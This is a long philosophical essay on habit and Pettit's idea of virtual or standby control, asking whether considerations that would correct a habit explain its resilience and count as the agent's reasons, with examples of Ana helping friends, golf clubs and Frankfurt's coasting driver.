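For people who always eat popcorn at the cinema, being there seems to have kept the habit going even when the popcorn was stale and no longer worth eating. This explains their behaviour better than supposing that they are less fussy about popcorn, because less fussy people would also have eaten it stale in the meeting room, and with either hand.

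Nothing suggests that people were trying to put the popcorn down, so this wasn't a failed stop. They may have noticed the taste and ignored that signal, or missed it because they were too absorbed in the film until eating became awkward. Asking them afterwards whether they liked the popcorn wouldn't settle which happened, because the question would itself direct their attention to the taste.

People can try to set their own alarm for such situations by deciding in advance, "If X happens, I will do Y." According to *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, such plans disrupted a habit participants had acquired over five days in the laboratory, but they didn't break unwanted smoking habits. Smoking is a less clear test than popcorn because a smoker who wants to quit usually also wants a cigarette.

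### Missed signals outside the laboratory

Santiago Amaya's paper "Out of Habit" (2020) concerns people who act out of habit in ways that conflict with what they believe. Suppose Ana moved house last month. On Friday she leaves work, drives to her old flat, and realises her mistake only when she sees someone else's curtains. She believes all along that she lives somewhere else, but for twenty minutes the belief has no effect on what she does. This is a missed signal, like Bob's failure to use the mathematics. Ana is also a counterexample to Lewis's claim that the correction comes at once, as is the driver who turns into the wrong lane abroad.

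Amaya nevertheless thinks that people can act intentionally in such cases. As Bermúdez and Felletti summarise his view, a habitual act is a way of carrying out an intention. Ana intends to go home, and taking the old route is how she does it. If that is right, her desire to go home was guiding her, and the only failure was that her belief about where home is didn't correct her route. Bermúdez and Felletti reply that a familiar cue can also set off a habit without any intention. Ana might have meant to go to the supermarket but turned towards the old flat because she always turned there.

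Baston (2022), in *Proactive control and agency*, gives a similar example with a better outcome. A driver who planned to buy petrol after work is heading straight home when she passes the petrol station, notices the conflict with her plan, and turns in. Baston, following the psychologist Todd Braver, calls this reactive control. The goal becomes active again only because the driver recognises a conflict. If the petrol station had been on another road, she would have driven home without buying any. Virtual control works in the same way, so it has the same weakness of depending on there being something to notice.

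People sometimes don't notice that a habit conflicts with their values, even when the evidence is in front of them. Baston describes a study in which people assessed job applications from Swedish and Arab-Muslim men. Assessors who showed prejudice on an indirect test rated the Arab-Muslim applicants lower, although the applications were equally good. An assessor who values fairness would want to correct this bias, but Baston argues that she can't do so reactively while unaware of it.

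He thinks she can still protect herself by keeping the goal of fairness in mind from the start, so that she attends to the qualifications. He calls this proactive control and supports it with findings that people who personally value being unprejudiced behave in less biased ways. Even if he is right, this doesn't support *virtual* control, because a goal she keeps in mind isn't on standby.

Pettit's kind of alarm might still help her if she can notice the results of her prejudice, even without detecting the prejudice itself. After rating forty applications, she might see that all her favourites have Swedish names, and stop to ask why. But she would need to look at many ratings together, because no single one would look wrong. People are therefore most likely to leave a habit uncorrected when its harm is spread thinly over many acts.

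### How much correction control requires

People don't correct themselves every time, so a claim of control can't require that they do. Control depends on the difference between how often someone does a thing when it serves her and how often she does it when it doesn't. Counting corrections isn't enough to show this. If Ana refused 60 per cent of her friends' burdensome requests and also 60 per cent of the easy ones, the burden wouldn't be controlling whether she refused. In de Wit and colleagues' speeded test the difference was large, 22.5 presses against 2.6. For habitual popcorn eaters in the cinema it was close to zero, so the quality of the popcorn had almost no control over how much they ate.

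There is no exact threshold for how large the difference must be, but saying that the consideration controls a habit would be misleading if the habit usually continues after it stops serving the person.

How quickly someone must correct a habit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Pete loses nothing if he takes ten seconds to realise that his umbrella is broken, but a driver on the wrong side of the road may have less than a second to react. If Ana does burdensome favours for a month and then cuts back, her interests may still control the pattern, even though they didn't affect the favours she did that month. A consideration can therefore control what someone does over a year without controlling each act.

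The person also has to make the correction unprompted, in the circumstances in which she normally acts from habit. If Pete would think of the broken umbrella only when his wife mentioned it, the control would depend on his wife. The setting matters too. In the popcorn experiments, the taste of the popcorn overrode the same habit in a meeting room but not in a cinema. Whether someone has virtual control therefore depends on both the habit and the setting, and people may have it over reaching for an umbrella but not over eating popcorn.

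## What a standby consideration explains

People usually explain an event by citing what caused it. If a ball breaks a window, the hailstorm that would have broken it an hour later is no part of the explanation. A standby consideration looks a lot like the hailstorm. When Ana says yes to a friend who needs an hour's help, her own interests don't cause her answer, so it is hard to see how they could explain it. Pettit raises this difficulty himself, and accepts that explanation normally requires citing actual causes and that self-interest on standby isn't an actual cause of anything people do.

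His answer is that a pattern of behaviour raises more than one question. Suppose Ana regularly drives friends to the station when they are going on holiday. One can ask about:

- its *emergence*, or why she started (perhaps a friend once missed a train);
- its *continuation*, or why she still does it (she has the habit, and she likes her friends);
- its *resilience*, or why she would go on doing it if something disturbed the pattern.

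Pettit concedes that self-interest may have no part in explaining why a pattern of behavior emerges or continues. But if Ana drifted into driving people all the way to the airport, she would eventually notice how much of her weekend it took and go back to dropping them at the station. Her interests explain why the pattern would survive that kind of drift, even if the drift never happens.

### The ball and the posts

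Pettit's illustration is a ball rolling in a straight line under Newton's laws, with little posts on either side. Nothing disturbs the ball, and it never touches a post. If something did push it, the posts would damp the force, and if it still strayed they would return it to its path.

The posts don't explain why the ball started rolling straight or why it continues to, since it would move the same way without them if nothing disturbed it. But if two such balls were rolling on two tables, only one of which had posts, and someone knocked both tables, only the ball between the posts would keep to its line. This difference between the tables exists before anyone knocks them, and the posts explain it. In Pettit's terms, they explain why the pattern persists across a range of contingencies, as opposed to a stretch of time.

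This can seem close to empty, since it amounts to saying that the ball would return to its line because the posts would send it back. Pettit would reply that people can know that something is resilient without knowing why. Someone might learn from experience that the ball keeps to its line and be puzzled until she noticed the posts. Or she might see the posts first, and only then realise that the ball can keep to its line despite being knocked. The posts also show which disturbances the ball would recover from. They would send it back after a sideways push, but not if someone lifted it off the table.

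### Roads and golf clubs

Lewis's work on conventions is Pettit's main social example. Two drivers approaching each other need to both keep right or both keep left, and either works. The convention of driving on the right solves this problem. On Pettit's reading, the problem explains why the convention would survive if people began to stray, since a driver who strayed would return to it to avoid being hit. Pettit argues that Lewis can't be explaining how the convention arose, since he gives no history of it, or what keeps drivers to it from day to day, which may be inertia or principle.

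Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, describes the result as a division of labour, in which rules explain why regularities persist and self-interest explains why they are resilient. The division can't be strict. A driver who strays on an empty road may go back simply because she remembers the rule, in which case the rule also contributes some resilience. Pettit can accept this, as he allows that a practice can have several sources of resilience.

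Pettit's other example is golf clubs. Suppose they spread purely because people enjoy playing golf. The clubs still benefit their members in other ways. They cost enough to exclude most people who aren't well off, they are within reach of the city, and a relaxed round of golf is a good way to get to know a client. When the fees go up, a member who has never considered what the club does for her career thinks about resigning, realises which contacts she would lose, and stays. A few others resign, find out what they have lost, and serve as a warning to the rest. He expects fewer people to leave than such a rise in fees would normally lead one to predict.

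The golfer's correction is more demanding than the driver's. The driver can hardly miss an oncoming lorry, but the golfer has to work out how her membership has benefited her. She also has to be able to protect that benefit by her own choice, which people can't always do. Some sociologists explain unequal rewards by their usefulness in filling important but unattractive jobs. Pettit points out that even if they are right, and everyone noticed the loss when rewards became more equal, no individual could restore the inequality alone. Its usefulness would make it resilient only if something like a government were disposed to step in. A practice's benefits therefore protect it only if somebody would notice them disappearing and could act.

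Pettit also applies the model to slavery in the American South. Slave-holders justified it in more or less religious terms, but he thinks their economic interests explain why it was so resilient. *Invisible-hand Explanations* (Dayer-Tieffenbach 2011) reports his view that an owner who began to act differently would soon have faced serious losses and been inclined to go back. These interests might have protected slavery against the second thoughts of individual owners, but they didn't protect it against a civil war. A claim that something is resilient therefore needs to specify what it is resilient to.

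The slavery case also suggests how to check such claims. If some owners did change their ways, historians can look at what happened to them. Pettit observes that when a pattern is resilient for a certain reason, that reason has often helped it survive past threats. If a golf club has raised its fees steeply three times, and members stayed each time after thinking about their contacts, the contacts are part of the club's actual history. They were on standby only in the years between the rises. The best evidence for a standby factor comes from occasions like these, when it was active. Few real patterns go undisturbed for long, so Pettit's position is easier to accept than the picture of the untouched ball suggests.

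### Equilibrium explanations

Pettit regards explanations of resilience as ordinary. Biologists and economists do something similar when they show that a system is in stable equilibrium, meaning that it tends to return to that state after a departure in any direction. His example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females.

Suppose a population of 100 males and 200 females produces 600 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males have six offspring on average and females have three. Parents who produce more sons than usual will therefore tend to have more grandchildren. If the tendency to produce sons is inherited, it will spread, and males will become more common. The advantage shrinks as the numbers even out and disappears at 1:1. If females became the rarer sex, parents of daughters would have the advantage instead.

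The biologist doesn't need to know whether the population started with too many males or too many females. In a passage that Dayer-Tieffenbach quotes, the philosopher Elliott Sober says that an equilibrium explanation places the actual trajectory, "whatever it may have been", within a broader structure. Pettit treats stable equilibrium as the limiting case of resilience.

The comparison supports him less than it might seem to. Fisher's account omits a population's history, but the factor it cites was at work in that history. Numbers of males and females vary by chance, and if Fisher is right, the ratio is close to 1:1 now because the advantage to parents of the rarer sex has pushed it back many times. The posts never pushed the ball, so they explain only what would have happened to it if it had strayed. Fisher's case shows that one can explain an outcome without tracing its particular causes,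 but not that a factor can explain an outcome without ever having operated.

### How resilient a pattern is

Some disturbances are much more likely than others, and this affects how much a standby factor is worth. Suppose that exactly one of three things will happen to a golf club in the next ten years. Its members' interest in keeping their contacts would see it through two of them:

| Disturbance | Chance | Do the contacts save the club? |
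|---|---|---|
| Fees rise sharply | 0.5 | Yes |
| A cheaper sports club opens nearby | 0.3 | Yes |
| Local firms move away | 0.2 | No, because the contacts move with them |

The club's resilience is the total probability of the disturbances it would survive, which is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Simply counting disturbances would give two out of three, even if the firms had a 0.8 chance of leaving and the other two disturbances had a 0.1 chance each. The weighted figure would then be only 0.2. Anyone thinking of lending the club money should prefer the weighted figure.

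Pettit mentions this sort of weighting in a note on biological fitness and sets it aside. He says a trait's fitness normally depends on how likely contingencies are as well as on how the trait would help its bearers cope with them. Dayer-Tieffenbach develops a similar idea from Pettit's later work. One pattern might survive in many possible situations, all far-fetched, and another in only a few likely ones. She treats these as differences in the degree and the quality of resilience, and thinks self-interest does well on quality because selfish behaviour is so common.

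Even the weighted figure can exaggerate what the contacts contribute. If members love golf enough to pay the higher fees anyway, the club would survive the fee rise without the contacts. The contacts would then make a difference only if the cheaper club opened, and would add 0.3, not 0.8. To measure how much resilience a standby factor provides, one has to compare how likely the pattern is to persist with the factor and without it.

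### Whether self-interest stabilises behaviour

In the cases so far, people returned to what they were doing before out of self-interest, but Ana also refused some of her friends' requests because of her interests. Tieffenbach (2016), in *The virtual reality of the invisible hand*, examines Pettit's model as a way of understanding invisible-hand explanations, which present social outcomes as the unintended result of many people pursuing their own interests. She finds the model helpful for this, but doubts that it reconciles the economic mind with the common mind, that is, the self-interested agent of economics with people as they ordinarily understand themselves.

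In her doctoral thesis, written under the name Dayer-Tieffenbach, she objects that Pettit's posts always return the ball to its path, whereas people who consult their own interests after an alarm need not decide to carry on as before. Pettit says that the agent will "rethink and probably reshape" what she is doing. Dayer-Tieffenbach suggests that self-interest may be more like the bumpers in a pinball machine, which knock the ball in all directions. If so, self-interest explains why the pattern is *fragile*. She concludes that the model explains resilience only where self-interested and selfless motives happen to favour the same behaviour, so that people consider their interests and find that the alarm was false.

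The golf club case fits this description, since the member looks at her bill, thinks it over, and stays. The driver's case doesn't, because when she wanders to the left the danger is real, and she has to change what she is doing to get back to the pattern. Dayer-Tieffenbach treats two kinds of disturbance as one. Sometimes the behaviour drifts while the old pattern would still serve the person well, and self-interest restores the pattern. At other times circumstances change so that the old pattern no longer serves her, and self-interest ends it. If everyone else in the country began driving on the left, for example, the driver's wish not to be hit would lead her to do the same.

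A defender of Pettit could add that the pattern needs a better description. "Ana does whatever her friends ask" is fragile, because it would collapse if they asked for too much. "Ana does what her friends ask, up to about four hours" is resilient, partly because of her interests. This reply is good if we describe the pattern before the disturbance occurs, but worthless if we can revise the description afterwards, because any change could then count as the persistence of some pattern. Even if Ana dropped all her friends, the defender could say that she had continued to do whatever suited her.

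The reply therefore answers the charge that self-interest can't stabilise anything, but it doesn't fully answer the doubt about reconciliation. Economists often want to explain *changes*, such as why people help less when helping becomes more burdensome. If Ana starts refusing because her friends have become more demanding, her interests are no longer on standby, and they explain her refusals as an ordinary cause. For the years before that, they explain only why her habit had the limits it had. An economist who said that she helped her friends all that time *because* it served her interests would still be wrong. Pettit can say that economists and ordinary people are both right because they answer different questions, but many economists may not have realised that they were answering the question he assigns to them.

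Pedro McDade is more impressed by the model. His dissertation, *Rationality and Self-Interest in Pettit's Model of Virtual Reality*, ranks it among the most sophisticated defences of the assumption of self-interest in economics, though he also criticises its shortcomings. He faults a few commentators, who have mostly discussed resilience, for passing over the claim about control.

McDade is right that the claim about control has to come first. If golfers never noticed what their membership was worth to them, there would be no resilience for their interests to explain. Still, it is understandable that the commentators looked for problems with resilience, since that is what control was supposed to explain.

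His praise is harder to assess, because one can defend other motives in the same way. A shopkeeper might charge as much as customers will pay, but lower his prices if they were about to ruin a neighbour. His kindness is on standby behind his self-interest. Dayer-Tieffenbach notes that Pettit doesn't make this symmetrical claim about selfless motives, and nothing in the idea of a standby cause rules it out. Pettit's best reply is that self-interest usually outweighs other motives when they conflict. If he is right, self-interest deserves its special place in economics, but the support comes from this claim about human nature, not from the model.

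### What is explained about a single act

Resilience is a property of patterns, but people mostly want reasons for particular acts. They want to know why Ana said yes on Tuesday, or why Pete took his umbrella this morning. Lewis's remark about habit was also about a particular act, but Pettit reinterprets it as a claim about why a convention is resilient. If standby causes explain only resilience, Pettit's interpretation doesn't give Lewis the explanation of a particular act that he wanted.

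Pettit has another idea that does apply to single events, which he and Frank Jackson introduced in 1990 and called program explanation. In one of their examples, a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule strikes the glass hard enough to crack it, and the boiling isn't an extra push. But the boiling makes it practically certain that some molecule will strike hard enough. In another example, a conductor is annoyed because someone coughs. The cough is Bob's, but anyone's cough would have annoyed the conductor. The property of boiling, or of being a cough from someone in the audience, "programs" for the result much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits physically produce.

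Suppose Ana says yes from habit, with her friendship on standby. If the habit had failed, she would have thought about her friend's trouble and said yes anyway. Her friendship therefore ensured that one thing or another would lead her to say yes. So it may seem to explain why she said yes, just as the boiling explains why the flask cracked.

The cases differ in how the property is related to the actual cause. The molecule that cracked the flask was part of the boiling water, and Bob's cough was a cough from someone in the audience. A standby cause, by contrast, is separate from the actual cause. If one assassin shoots a president while a second waits in case the first misses, the second makes the president's death almost certain but isn't the reason he dies. If Ana's friendship were at work in the habit itself, as boiling is in the movement of the molecules, it could explain why she said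 yes, but then it wouldn't be on standby.

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* divides an explanation into a base, which is what actually happened, and a link, a conditional connecting the base to the result. For the annoyed conductor, the most informative base is that Bob coughed, and the most informative link is that if *anyone* coughs, the conductor is annoyed. For Ana, the standby link would be that if her habit failed, her friendship would lead her to say yes. Her habit didn't fail on Tuesday, so this link had no base. The link can still help to explain her resilience, which is a matter of what she would do if things went wrong.

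The same work argues that it is good for an explanation to hold across many possible circumstances only because this is a sign that the explanation is informative. Pettit doesn't rely on the opposite view, because in his account the thing that holds across many circumstances is the pattern of behaviour he wants to explain.

A single act can be secure much as a pattern can. Perhaps Ana would have said yes on Tuesday even if she had been tired, or if the friend had asked clumsily. Her friendship could explain why she would have said yes in any case, but that isn't the same as explaining why she did say yes. Similarly, a sprinkler system that has never gone off explains why a warehouse is safe from fire, but if nobody has dropped a match, it doesn't explain why the warehouse isn't on fire this afternoon.

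A standby consideration can have more to do with a single act if it has intervened before. Suppose that last spring Ana actually started driving friends to the airport, noticed what it was doing to her weekends, and went back to the station. Her interests then help explain why she turns off at the station today, just as a post that a ball struck a minute ago helps explain the ball's present course. But this is an ordinary causal explanation, which relies on the effect her interests had last spring. It gains nothing from the fact that they would correct her again today. If she had since stopped caring about her weekends, the same history would still explain why she turned off at the station.

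## Whether a standby consideration is the agent's reason

Even if a standby consideration doesn't explain a particular act, it might still make the act the agent's own and give it its purpose. In a well-known example from Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper "The Problem of Action", a driver is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and he is happy with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver was prepared to intervene if necessary and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. He thinks a bodily movement is likewise purposive if certain causes would correct it when it went off course, even if they never have to.

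*Habits in action* (Pollard 2002) applies this idea to habit. Pollard says a person has rational intervention control over her behaviour if she can notice when it would be rationally appropriate to intervene, and can then intervene appropriately. On his habitual walk to work, for example, he goes around a crowd standing in his way, and he doesn't set out if floods have closed his workplace. People would think him absent-minded or stupid if he ignored such things, and "it was a habit of mine" would be a feeble excuse. Pollard concludes that we are responsible for what we do from habit even when nothing requires us to intervene, whereas we aren't responsible for a nervous tic.

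This is a good argument that habitual acts belong to the agent, but a weaker one that she does them for a reason. Pollard himself says a childminder can have this kind of control over children while listening to them on a baby alarm in another room. The children's game is under his control, but it would be odd to look for *his* reason for playing it. Pollard also points out that only the interventions would have to be done for reasons. He argues that when we act from habit, we often act rationally but not for reasons.

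Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver leaves the same gap. He may be coasting to save petrol or because he enjoys the quiet, and he would brake for a bend in either case. Considering more of the circumstances in which he would intervene might show which reason is his. If he learned that coasting saves no petrol, he would put the car back in gear in the first case but not in the second. So anyone who tries to identify an agent's reason from her readiness to intervene has to look at exactly what would make her intervene.

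### Morality in the background

Moral philosophers have described the same structure across a whole life. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, imagines a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. On a professional's advice, he thinks less about winning and comes to love playing for its own sake. His game improves, and he would have abandoned the new attitude if it hadn't.

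Railton thinks people can relate to morality in this way. Juan looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan replies that the world is better for having relationships like theirs. He doesn't ordinarily act just for the sake of doing what is right, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible.

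Barbara Herman's 1981 paper on Kant gives the motive of duty a similar function and calls it a "limiting condition". Course notes from Pomona College compare it to a car buyer's wish to be economical. This wish rules out an expensive model that is no better for his purposes, but it doesn't make him want a car. Duty is unusual among limiting conditions because it can also move someone to act by itself.

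These examples show that a consideration can regulate what someone does without being on his mind, but they count against calling it his reason. Railton is answering the complaint that a morality concerned with the general good alienates people from those they love. If Juan's readiness to change his life made the general good his reason for looking after Linda, the complaint would still apply. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that it applies even if the general good isn't his reason, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Their objection doesn't depend on the general good being Juan's motive, so it doesn't support the claim that a standby consideration is a reason.

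Herman doesn't treat a limiting condition as enough either. In *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, Isserow (2022) says Herman thinks an act has moral worth only if duty is the primary motive, the one that leads the agent to act. Other Kantians hold that a person can act from duty even when kindness moves her and duty serves only to stop her if kindness would lead her to do wrong.

Isserow distinguishes two versions of their view. In the first, duty is a filter: Beth is willing to help John move house only if she judges it permissible. In the second, duty is a bodyguard who sleeps until something signals danger. Isserow finds an example of the second in Pettit, who wrote in 2015 that a good consequentialist would help a friend move apartments without a second thought, but would stop to deliberate if the friend wanted help moving a body. Only the bodyguard is on standby, because the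 filter requires Beth to judge whether helping is permissible.

Isserow objects that a sleeping bodyguard deserves no credit for what Beth does. Suppose Beth and Don share a university project, and Don makes excuses until she has done all of it. The project gets a high grade, and Don assures her that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. He still deserves no credit for the success. Paul Benson, who defends something like the bodyguard, would reply that without it Beth's kindness leads her to do the right thing only by accident. Isserow thinks this demands too much. A woman who holds a stranger's baby to help the stranger board a train may deserve credit, even if she would have refused had she been wearing a Gucci blouse.

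The blouse example bears on reasons as well as credit. The stranger's need was the woman's reason, although it would have counted for less with her than her clothes. So a person can act for a reason that has rather little control over what she does, and control isn't necessary for acting on a consideration that one has in mind. It might still be sufficient when the agent has nothing in mind, as Beth did. Don would have been irrelevant partly because someone else had done the work, whereas no other consideration has produced an act that comes from habit.

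### Three considerations behind one act

Suppose that Ana helps a friend move house. She said yes from habit, and on the day she carries his boxes while thinking about a film. Three things are true of her:

- If helping had put her job at risk, she would have stopped.
- If the friendship had ended, she would have helped anyway for the £100 he was offering to pay a helper.
- If someone asked her why she was helping, she would say that he is a friend.

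Her job, the money and the friendship each make some counterfactual true, but only the friendship looks like her reason.

Her job is the easiest consideration to rule out as her reason for helping, because an agent's reason has to be something she takes to favour the act. Her job is a veto, since a risk to it would have counted against helping. It is safe on Saturday, but it would be just as safe if she stayed at home, so its safety is no reason to carry boxes.

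The money is harder to rule out, because it does favour helping and, as a back-up reason, would have been enough by itself. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* describes a related dispute among Kant's readers, in which Richard Henson holds that an act has moral worth when duty would have been sufficient by itself to produce it. If being sufficient by itself also made something the agent's reason, the money would qualify. Noa Latham doubts that a person can have several motives but act on only one of them. If this is impossible, Ana couldn't help out of friendship alone while also wanting £100.

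Herman's answer, as Isserow presents it, is that an incentive becomes a motive only when the agent adopts it as her reason for acting. This would rule out the money as Ana's motive if she had thought about both considerations and chosen to act on the friendship. But she didn't choose between them, because she wasn't thinking about either.

Without the friendship, she would still have helped, because the £100 she was offered gave her a back-up reason. So we also can't explain what makes friendship her reason by saying simply that she wouldn't have helped without it. It would be strange if an offer she has ignored stopped friendship from being her reason.

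What distinguishes the friendship is that her *habit* depends on it. If the friendship had ended, she would have stopped to think when he asked, even if she had then decided to do it for the money. If he had withdrawn the offer of money, she would have carried on without a pause. And if her habit had simply lapsed that Saturday, with everything else as it was, she would have thought of her friend and gone to help him. This suggests three conditions for a standby consideration to be the agent's reason:

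1. She takes it to favour the act.
2. If it had been missing and she had noticed, she would have stopped acting from habit, whatever she did next.
3. If the habit had lapsed and nothing else had changed, she would have done the act because of this consideration.

| Condition | A risk to her job | The £100 | The friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes it to favour helping | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her habit would have stopped without it | No | No | Yes |
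| It would have replaced a lapsed habit | No | No | Yes |

Her readiness to cite friendship is evidence that the conditions hold, but it isn't one of them. She might also cite friendship because it sounds better than money.

The three conditions still admit considerations that are not the agent's reason. Suppose Ana agrees to help a friend because she can't bear to disappoint people and imagines how disappointed he would be if she refused. She also values the friendship. She would reconsider helping if it ended, and if she lost her dread of disappointing people, she would help out of friendship. The friendship then meets all three conditions, but her actual reason was that he would be disappointed. So a fourth condition is needed, that the agent is not already acting on some other consideration.

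This makes friendship her reason only by default. A defender can say that habit doesn't compete with friendship as dread does, because dread gives her a consideration in favour of helping and habit doesn't. A critic can reply that if she isn't acting on any other consideration, perhaps she isn't acting on any consideration at all. The four conditions pick out the best candidate for her reason, but they don't show that it is good enough to count as one.

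### Dispositions that something would block or remove

The second and third conditions are counterfactuals, and a counterfactual can be false even though the disposition behind it is present. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a live electric wire attached to a device that would make it dead as soon as a conductor touched it, so no current would flow. In a similar example from 1997, David Lewis described a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would make it unbreakable the moment anyone struck it. The device and the sorcerer would remove the disposition, whereas packing material around a fragile glass blocks the disposition but leaves it in place.

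Ana's friendship could be like the sorcerer's glass. Suppose her habit of helping lapses only when she is exhausted, and exhaustion makes her stop caring about anyone. On Saturday she is well rested and fond of her friend. If her habit had lapsed, her fondness would have gone too, and she would have stayed at home. Or suppose her fondness would have survived, but her sister, who dislikes the friend, was ready to talk her out of going if she hesitated. In both cases the third condition is false. Yet Ana wasn't exhausted and her sister never intervened, so it is hard to believe that either possibility stops friendship from being her reason.

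The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose Ana feels nothing for this man, but if she had hesitated, her sister would have reminded her of everything he had done for her, and Ana would have immediately grown fond of him. The third condition could then be true of her even though she had no friendly feeling to act on.

Lewis's remedy is to mention whatever the disposition consists in, which for the glass is some feature of its structure. Roughly, the glass is fragile because if someone struck it and it kept this feature for long enough, the feature and the blow would together cause it to break. Similarly, if Ana's habit had lapsed and she had *kept* her fondness for her friend, that fondness would have led her to help. This is true even if exhaustion would in fact have destroyed the fondness. The remedy doesn't deal with the hostile sister, who would leave the fondness in place, so we also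 have to suppose that nobody interferes. What counts as interference is vague, but that doesn't stop us from calling a well-packed glass fragile.

The remedy preserves Ana's friendship as a disposition, but not as a means of control. If the steering wheel of Frankfurt's car were jammed, the driver would still be disposed to turn it at a bend, but he wouldn't be guiding the car because he couldn't intervene effectively. Similarly, Ana's friendship has little control over her helping if it would disappear whenever her habit lapsed. Someone who still thinks friendship is her reason must be relying on the fact that she cares about her friend, rather than on what her caring could correct.

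This distinction matters for attempts to define guidance in terms of dispositions. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, wants to base an account of action on Frankfurt's idea, and suggests that the ability to intervene might consist in having certain dispositions. The jammed steering wheel shows that a disposition in the driver isn't enough, because the car also has to respond to him.

### Whether only actual causes matter

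Some philosophers think that what would have happened is irrelevant. Frankfurt is an important source for this view too. He argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for what he does even if another person would have made him do it had he not done it on his own. Pollard notes that this may conflict with Frankfurt's 1978 paper, in which the driver counts as guiding the car because of what he would have done.

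John Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop the earlier argument in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their example, Sally is steering a car to the right. The car has dual controls, and if she had shown any sign of going another way, her instructor would have taken over and turned it right, so she could not have made the car go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza think she is still responsible for the turn because she actually guides the car through it. They consider the instructor's readiness to intervene irrelevant.

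Pollard replies that Sally's guidance also involves counterfactuals. Fischer and Ravizza describe her as guiding the car "carefully", which suggests that she is watching the road and would correct the steering if she needed to. Pollard also argues that only the agent's own readiness to intervene gives her control, so a case in which an outsider could intervene proves little about habits. He adds that we wouldn't ordinarily describe someone as acting from habit if outsiders were standing by to take over.

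*A theory of assessability for reasonableness* (Forcehimes 2025) contains a case that is harder to dismiss. You think about the dangers of crashing and put on your seat belt. Without your knowledge, the car has been scanning your brain. If it hadn't detected the pattern that always precedes your putting on a seat belt, it would have altered your brain to make you put it on. It does nothing, because you put the belt on yourself. Forcehimes concludes that whether an attitude or act can be assessed as reasonable or unreasonable depends only on the sequence of events that actually caused or sustained it. His conclusion is about assessability, but it is easy to extend to the agent's reason. Your reason for putting on the belt was the danger, and the safety system had nothing to do with it.

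The safety system is a standby cause, much as friendship is when Ana acts from habit. Pollard could say that the system is external to you, whereas the friendship is Ana's own. This explains why you aren't responsible for what the car is set to do and why Ana can take some credit for being a good friend, but not why the friendship should be her reason. If neither standby factor contributed anything, it is hard to see how one of them could be the agent's reason for acting just because it was inside the agent.

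A better reply is to describe the actual causes more fully. Fischer and Ravizza don't object to every counterfactual. Forcehimes discusses a view adapted from theirs, which considers how the mechanism that produced an act would respond to reasons in other circumstances. Perhaps Ana's habit includes watching how things stand with her friend. Pollard, following Ryle, says that people do things with care and vigilance, and compares this to a shepherd who watches his sheep and would rescue one that strayed. The shepherd is watching even on a day when no sheep strays. If Ana's friendship keeps her watchful in a similar way, it is already influencing her while she carries boxes, and so is one of the actual causes.

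But then the consideration isn't purely on standby. The reply fails if Ana isn't particularly sensitive to the state of the friendship and would think about it only when something unrelated made her stop. The second condition helps, since it requires her to stop when she notices that the friendship is gone. But she could meet that condition just by being *able* to notice, without watching for anything.

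Forcehimes also objects to requiring that a mechanism respond to reasons in a "suitably wide" range of circumstances. He argues that any boundary would be arbitrary, because the range could always be slightly larger or smaller. He acknowledges that control comes in degrees, but he thinks an act is either open to assessment as reasonable or it isn't. If Ana would notice a friend's disloyalty in six cases out of ten, or in only three, it is unclear whether friendship is her reason.

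This objection is less serious for an account of reasons than for a theory of what can be reasonable. People often say they did something partly for one reason and partly for another, and sometimes there may be no fact about whether a minor consideration was one of their reasons. An account of an agent's reasons can have vague boundaries if the reasons themselves do.

### Circularity

Pollard's definition of control raises another difficulty because it requires an ability to notice when it is rationally appropriate to intervene, and he explains rational intervention as intervention "for reasons". If we say that friendship is Ana's reason for helping because she would intervene for reasons of friendship, we explain acting for a reason in terms of itself. The explanation is also circular if we say that her habit goes wrong when it conflicts with her reasons, and that her reasons are whatever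 would correct it when it goes wrong.

One way to avoid the circularity is to distinguish the two acts. If Ana heard that her friend had been lying about her, she would put down the box, think about the lies, and go home because of them. Going home would be a deliberate act, and we can explain what it is to do *that* for a reason in some other way, perhaps by a causal theory like Davidson's. We can then use the deliberate act to explain the habitual one. However, this makes habitual action for a reason depend on a more basic kind of acting for a reason.

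It also requires the interventions to be deliberate. Pollard allows that some may be exercises of other habits, and some of his smaller corrections, such as walking around a crowd, could happen without thought. If walking around the crowd for a reason required another standby consideration, and that intervention were also habitual, the explanation would never end. So at least some interventions must be done for reasons that don't depend on a further standby consideration.

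Another approach is to avoid the words "gone wrong" and list the facts that would make Ana stop helping. The list might include that her friend had lied about her, had already hired movers, or was only pretending to be ill. If she were really helping for the money, the list would be different and would include that he couldn't pay. We could then tell which consideration is behind the habit by finding out which list is true of her.

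The list alone isn't sufficient, because things can interrupt a habit without being considerations. A loud bang would make Ana put down her box, but it has nothing to do with why she is helping. We have to add that she would stop because she saw the fact as bearing on whether to help. To explain that, we need the deliberate act of going home because of the lies. The two replies therefore work best together. The list identifies the consideration, and the deliberate act explains what it is for Ana to respond to it as a reason.

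Di Nucci addresses a related circularity in Frankfurt's account. If an action is something the agent controls, and controlling it is a further action, then the definition of action presupposes another action. Di Nucci avoids this by treating guidance as passive, so the driver can be in control of his car without doing anything to control it.

### Whether Ana helps because of the friendship

Davidson's requirement that a person act *because* of her reason still has to be met. The four conditions meet part of it, since they distinguish the friendship from the £100 even though Ana has both reasons to help and is thinking of neither. Someone who rejects causal theories can say that this was the distinction Davidson wanted, and that "because" marks it.

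However, "because" was also supposed to explain why Ana acted. If friendship is only on standby, it can explain why her helping is resilient, but not why she carried these boxes. One can therefore use "because" to distinguish the reason she acts on from the reasons she merely has, but the word then loses much of its usual meaning.

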